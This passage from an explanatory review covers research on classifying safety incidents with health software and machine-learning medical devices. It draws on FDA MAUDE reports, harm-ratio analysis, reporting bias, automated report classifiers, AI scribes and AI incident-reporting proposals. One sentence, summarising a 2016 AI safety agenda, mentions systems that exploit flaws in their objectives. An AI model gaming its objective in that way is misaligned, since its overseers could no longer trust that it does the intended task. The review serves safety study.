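But the 24 categories do not cover scale, which an analyst has to record elsewhere, or show whether one problem led to another. If a coder enters both "use error" and "functionality" for the wrong dose, only the free text shows that the list caused the slip. A manager who sees a yearly total of use errors will probably not read the free text or the group's papers. Reporting forms could ask when a fault began, how many patients it affected and which problem led to which. Jabin accepts that such additions help, but thinks they cannot remove the limits.

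He calls classification indispensable for surveillance and learning, and recommends combining it with methods that preserve the sequence and setting of events. An April 2026 case report, *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data*, takes this approach to a failure in a heart intensive care unit, using the Sydney classification alongside other frameworks. Combining methods is practical for one serious incident, but much harder for a hospital that receives 30,000 reports a year.

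The claim about "use error" has the most direct consequences for patients, and Jabin's paper supports it with argument and earlier literature rather than new data. Researchers could test it by giving safety managers the same incident involving a drop-down list under different labels, then comparing how many ask for training and how many ask for a new list.

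## From health software to medical AI (2021 to 2026)

A machine-learning device is a regulated medical device with at least one function that its makers trained on data instead of programming by hand. In 2021 David Lyell, Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues studied the machine-learning devices that the FDA had approved for clinicians. Most of those that offered a diagnosis or recommended a treatment were assistive, meaning a clinician had to confirm the output and remained responsible for the decision. The safety of such a device therefore depends partly on how people use it, which the Sydney group already had a method for studying.

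In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Ying Wang, Coiera and Magrabi applied the classification to MAUDE reports from January 2015 to October 2021. Lyell and Wang designed and conducted the study, with advice from Magrabi and Coiera.

### Finding the devices

The FDA did not reliably record which devices used machine learning, so the researchers took 508 device names from seven journal articles and an online list kept by the American College of Radiology, and searched MAUDE for each one. Most of the earlier lists did not explain how their compilers had confirmed the use of machine learning. The researchers read the approval documents and the manufacturer's marketing material for every device that appeared in a report, and kept the device only if one of these mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning or a specific method such as a neural network. They also dropped devices that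 only supply data to separate machine-learning software, as some glucose monitors do. This left 266 events involving 25 devices.

The check depends on manufacturers' descriptions of their own products and doesn't show how much of a device uses machine learning. One heart test in the sample uses deep learning only to trace the coronary arteries on a CT scan. A conventional physics model then calculates the blood flow. If the result is wrong, readers can rarely tell from a report which part failed.

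### What went wrong

Lyell and Wang classified each event independently and then agreed on a single category, the main cause. The group's earlier studies had allowed several problems per event. They added three categories to the classification:

- contraindicated use, in which someone uses a device for a purpose or patient that its instructions exclude
- errors in task execution, such as choosing the wrong settings
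- algorithm errors, in which the device turns its input into a wrong result.

| Stage | Events | Share | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data input to the device | 218 | 82% | A scanner breaks down and captures nothing (203); an image has artefacts or missing parts (15) |
| Processing in the device | 28 | 11% | Algorithm errors, such as a wrong heart rate or insulin dose (25); other software faults (3) |
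| User's input | 11 | 4% | Wrong settings; a patient in the wrong position |
| Contraindicated use | 7 | 3% | A consumer relies on a heart monitor to rule out a heart attack |
| Output from the device | 1 | under 1% | The software freezes while someone views images |

These published counts add up to 265, one short of the total. The researchers classed 248 events (93%) as device problems, which involve the machine, and 18 (7%) as use problems, which involve human factors.

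Hazards accounted for 175 events (66%), harm for 43 (16%), near misses for 11 (4%) and complaints for five (2%). The other 32 either disrupted care or had no consequences. The results section gives 3% for disrupted care and 9% for no consequences, but the abstract gives the reverse.

Two of the harmful events were deaths. In one, a user had replaced the manufacturer's settings on an ultrasound machine, and the scan did not show a leaking heart valve. In the other, an anonymous reporter blamed insulin-dosing software for lowering patients' blood sugar too fast, but the manufacturer could not confirm the events.

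One mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 events. Many were mechanical failures, such as the arm holding the X-ray equipment moving without a command, a part breaking off or the machine overheating. A mammography machine with no machine learning could fail in the same ways, so the 82% figure largely reflects the hardware of one product. Algorithm errors made up 9% of the full sample, but they could make up as many as 25 of the 82 events (30%) from other products.

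### A normal reading during a heart attack

Five events involved an over-the-counter heart monitor that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The monitor can detect several abnormal rhythms but not a heart attack, in which a blocked artery deprives the heart muscle of blood. The heart may keep a normal rhythm during a heart attack.

In each event, a person having a heart attack took a reading and received the result "normal sinus rhythm". One had a completely blocked artery, delayed seeking emergency care because of the result, and believed the delay had probably caused more damage. Another called an ambulance two minutes after a reassuring reading. Of the other three, one sought care without delay, one may have delayed, and the report is unclear about whether the third did.

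The manufacturer attributed the events to use error because the labelling stated that the monitor does not detect heart attacks. The researchers also classed the events as contraindicated use, but were more sympathetic to the users. A consumer may not know the difference between an abnormal rhythm and a heart attack, and is unlikely to work it out while having chest pain.

The readings may well have been correct, so a more accurate algorithm would not necessarily have helped. A warning beside each normal result might help more than a line in the instructions. As Jabin warns, calling the events "use errors" makes that remedy easier to overlook.

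### Testing the harm ratio

Human-factors problems were again rarer and more often harmful:

| Problem | Harm | No harm | Total | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-factors | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
| Machine | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13% |

Dividing 10/18 by 33/248 gives a relative risk of 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7), compared with about 3.75 in the English study.

The mammography device does not explain the ratio. Based on the published list of injuries, it appears to have accounted for 25 of the 33 harmful machine problems and one of the ten harmful human-factors problems. If that was its only human-factors problem, then without the device, 9 of 17 human-factors problems and 8 of 65 machine problems were harmful, and the rate of harm was still 4.3 times as high for human-factors problems.

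The ratio depends more on the definition of harm. In 23 of the 43 harmful events, the harm was extra X-ray exposure, usually because staff had to repeat a scan. All 23 appear to have been machine problems. Without them, machine problems and human-factors problems account for ten harmful events each, even though human-factors problems made up only 7% of the sample. The ratio then rises to about 14.

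The most serious objection is that manufacturers must report a potentially dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody, but need not report a user's harmless mistake. MAUDE therefore receives reports of a much larger share of harmless machine problems than of harmless human-factors problems, which inflates the ratio.

Only 57 missing reports of harmless mistakes, across 25 devices in nearly seven years, would be enough to produce the whole difference. With them, the sample would have included 65 harmless human-factors problems instead of eight, and the risk of harm would have been 10 in 75, or 13%, the same as for machine problems. The real number of unreported mistakes is probably much higher.

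Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports, which may add to the bias, because a company has more reason to blame the user when a patient is injured than when its machine stops working. The English data had similar gaps, so the agreement between the two studies is weak confirmation. The ratio is reasonable evidence that human-factors problems serious enough to be reported to MAUDE often involve harm, but it can't show that using these devices wrongly is four times as dangerous as a malfunction.

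Research on recalls provides a partial check on how common the problems are. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) examined 903 devices and the types of problem reported for those later recalled. The most common were problems with how people used the software (12 recalled devices), faults in its operation (11) and unexpected output (10). Counting devices instead of events prevents a single device with many events from dominating the results. Human-factors problems may therefore be less rare than the 7% figure suggests, but the recall counts don't show which type of problem causes more harm.

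### Did safety research focus too narrowly on algorithms?

Lyell said in Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* that most attention had gone to the algorithms, including bias from their training data, and that much of the work was theoretical or based on simulations. The 2023 paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, among work that focuses on algorithms giving a wrong output for a particular input.

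That description fits only part of the 2016 agenda. One of its five problems, distributional shift, concerns systems that meet data unlike their training data. The others include harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in their objectives, and supervising systems when human feedback is scarce. But the agenda barely covers problems such as a tired clinician, a broken scanner or a customer who misunderstands a correct reading, so the broader criticism is fair.

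The MAUDE database is poorly suited to detecting algorithm failures, so its data do not show that algorithms are a minor source of danger. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain why with an example in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still be correct, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly unreliable, but no single case would reveal this.

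Lyell and colleagues mention a real example of the same difficulty, a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed much worse in hospitals than its manufacturer had claimed, scoring 0.63 rather than 0.73 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers found this by comparing predictions with outcomes for many patients, but a nurse who saw one missed case would have had little reason to report a malfunction.

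Babic and colleagues also studied 943 MAUDE reports on devices approved from 2010 to 2023. None included the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional. In both reports coded as deaths, the reporter did not attribute the death to the device. In another case, a patient received a false negative from a heart test that combines deep learning with a physics model, and the manufacturer later traced the mistake to a human analyst. Lyell and colleagues classed a false negative from this kind of test as an algorithm error, so whether an error is attributed to the algorithm may depend on how thoroughly someone has investigated it.

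The two studies also differ in which devices they count as AI. Of Babic and colleagues' 943 reports, 594 involved just two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Lyell and colleagues excluded blood glucose meters because they found no evidence in the approvals that the meters used machine learning. Any percentage for "AI devices" in MAUDE therefore depends heavily on a few products and on whether researchers classified them as AI.

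The high share of malfunctions is more consistent across studies. Under the FDA's own codes, malfunctions make up 89% of Lyell and colleagues' events and 91% of Babic and colleagues' reports. They make up 94% of the 489 events in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). For devices without AI, Babic and colleagues found a share of 77%.

### Finding the events automatically

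The FDA receives too many device reports for anyone to repeat the 2023 search by hand every month. Wang, Lyell and colleagues tried to automate it in *Automating the Identification of Safety Events Involving Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They trained text classifiers, programs that learn which words distinguish one kind of report from another, on 275 known machine-learning events and about 5.4 million other reports. One classifier used only the report's text, a second added the brand name, a third instead added the general type of device, and a fourth used all three.

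The fourth classifier did best on the reports held back for testing, missing four of 68 machine-learning events. But when the researchers ran it on 895,627 newer reports, it flagged 7,707, far too many to be useful. It had probably learned details of the old events that did not apply to new ones.

The other three classifiers together flagged 52 of the newer events, and the researchers confirmed 40 as genuine. These included all 29 events that all three classifiers flagged, but those 29 involved devices the researchers already knew about, and 26 of them concerned data capture by imaging systems. Only the classifier that used text alone found new devices, and it also raised all 12 false alarms. The method therefore looks more useful for monitoring known products than for finding unfamiliar ones.

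The three classifiers also found a smaller share of the machine-learning events in the test than Wang and colleagues report. The published range is 72% to 76%, but the classifiers missed between 22 and 27 of the 68 events, so they found 60% to 68%. Nobody knows how many they missed among the newer reports.

Two of the new events involved a consumer ECG monitor, and this time the algorithm was at fault. The monitor reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a user who had ventricular tachycardia, which is often more dangerous. Another user had atrial fibrillation, but the monitor showed a normal rhythm. Unlike the heart attack patients, this second user relied on the monitor for something it was supposed to detect.

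Classifiers that count words can miss what a sentence means, so the group turned to language models. In *Applying large language models to AI safety*, Wang and Magrabi (2025) describe a platform that uses BERT, an openly available model that interprets each word using the words around it. Their conference abstract gives no performance figures. They write that about 16% of the safety events reported to the FDA over six years involved harm or death, but this figure appears to cover only the 266 machine-learning events, not all device reports.

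### AI scribes

AI scribes turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft clinical note. Automatic searches of MAUDE will miss most problems with them because many commercial scribes fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue that doctors adopted scribes before there was good evidence that they were safe.

In the editorial, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro write that an AI scribe may invent a symptom or leave out an important detail. Even an accurate draft may weaken a doctor's reasoning, because writing a note makes the doctor decide what matters and test possible diagnoses. In one trial of software for drafting assessments before anaesthesia, experts judged that about one draft in six would harm clinical decisions. Tired and overloaded doctors make mistakes too, so Coiera and Fraile-Navarro want researchers to compare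 patients' outcomes with and without scribes. They suggest mandatory incident reporting for generative medical AI as one possible rule.

In a reply titled *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) point out that after a note is signed, staff copy and summarise it and other AI tools use it as input, so a small error can spread through the patient's record. An incident report on the original mistake would capture little of this spread.

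Clinicians are also discussing AI scribe failures on Reddit. Researchers collected 2,267 passages about these failures from 162 threads for *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026). The passages are not a count of separate, confirmed incidents, but they show that clinicians have plenty to report.

### Other classifications and reporting channels

Hose, Handley and colleagues, in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, built their scheme around two stages, input to the AI system and output from it. They tested it on two applications:

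| Application | Tested on | Errors | Omissions | Clinical significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for patients | 27 medical queries | 45 | 42% | 50% low, 25% moderate, 25% high |
| AI scribe | 11 simulated visits | 66 | 83% | 55% low, 45% moderate |

The scribe made an average of six errors per visit. Incident reports can't provide this kind of rate, but they can describe what actually happened to a patient, whereas Hose and colleagues judged how significant the errors could be.

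The two schemes would also record the same mistake differently. If a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy and the doctor signs the note without noticing, a coder using Hose and colleagues' scheme would record an omission in the output. A coder using the 2023 Sydney method would have to choose between an algorithm error and the doctor's failure to check. The first scheme is more precise for improving the scribe, but a hospital deciding how doctors should review drafts needs to know about both failures.

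ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, has expanded its confidential reporting network, which dates from 1972, to cover AI explicitly (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). The network accepts reports on AI scribes and chatbots as well as regulated devices, and ECRI's own engineers and clinical specialists investigate them. That could correct some of the bias in manufacturers' accounts. In an ECRI survey of 124 hospital safety and quality leaders, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% knew of an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

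Pennsylvania's database of hospital incidents is another alternative to MAUDE. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) describes a preliminary search of it for events involving AI. Sources like these could help test the harm ratio if staff also report mistakes that hurt nobody.

### Influence on AI safety

The 2023 study has had a clear but modest influence on research into the safety of medical AI. The US government's patient safety website listed it within weeks of publication. Babic and colleagues discuss its finding about human-factors problems, although they misname it "Correia et al." in the text. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) use the study's 266 events as evidence for a framework that traces a risk from the AI system through clinicians' decisions to the patient. They also warn that reports of such events rarely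 separate the AI from the hardware around it.

Coiera and Magrabi's research has had less visible influence on AI safety outside medicine. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw lessons from nine industries, including health care, for reporting incidents that involve systems such as chatbots. Their long reference list contains no paper led by Magrabi, Coiera or Lyell. The nearest connection is a 2014 chapter on incident reporting in radiology that Runciman co-wrote. This is only one proposal, but a citation would have been natural in it.

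Wei and Heim distinguish hazards, near misses and harm much as patient safety researchers do, and they report that the AI field has no agreed way to classify or investigate incidents. The Sydney group has worked on both problems since the late 2000s. Its classification, built from hospital software reports, would need major additions to cover general-purpose AI. For example, it has no obvious category for a deepfake fraud that cost a company $25.6 million, one of the incidents Wei and Heim cite.
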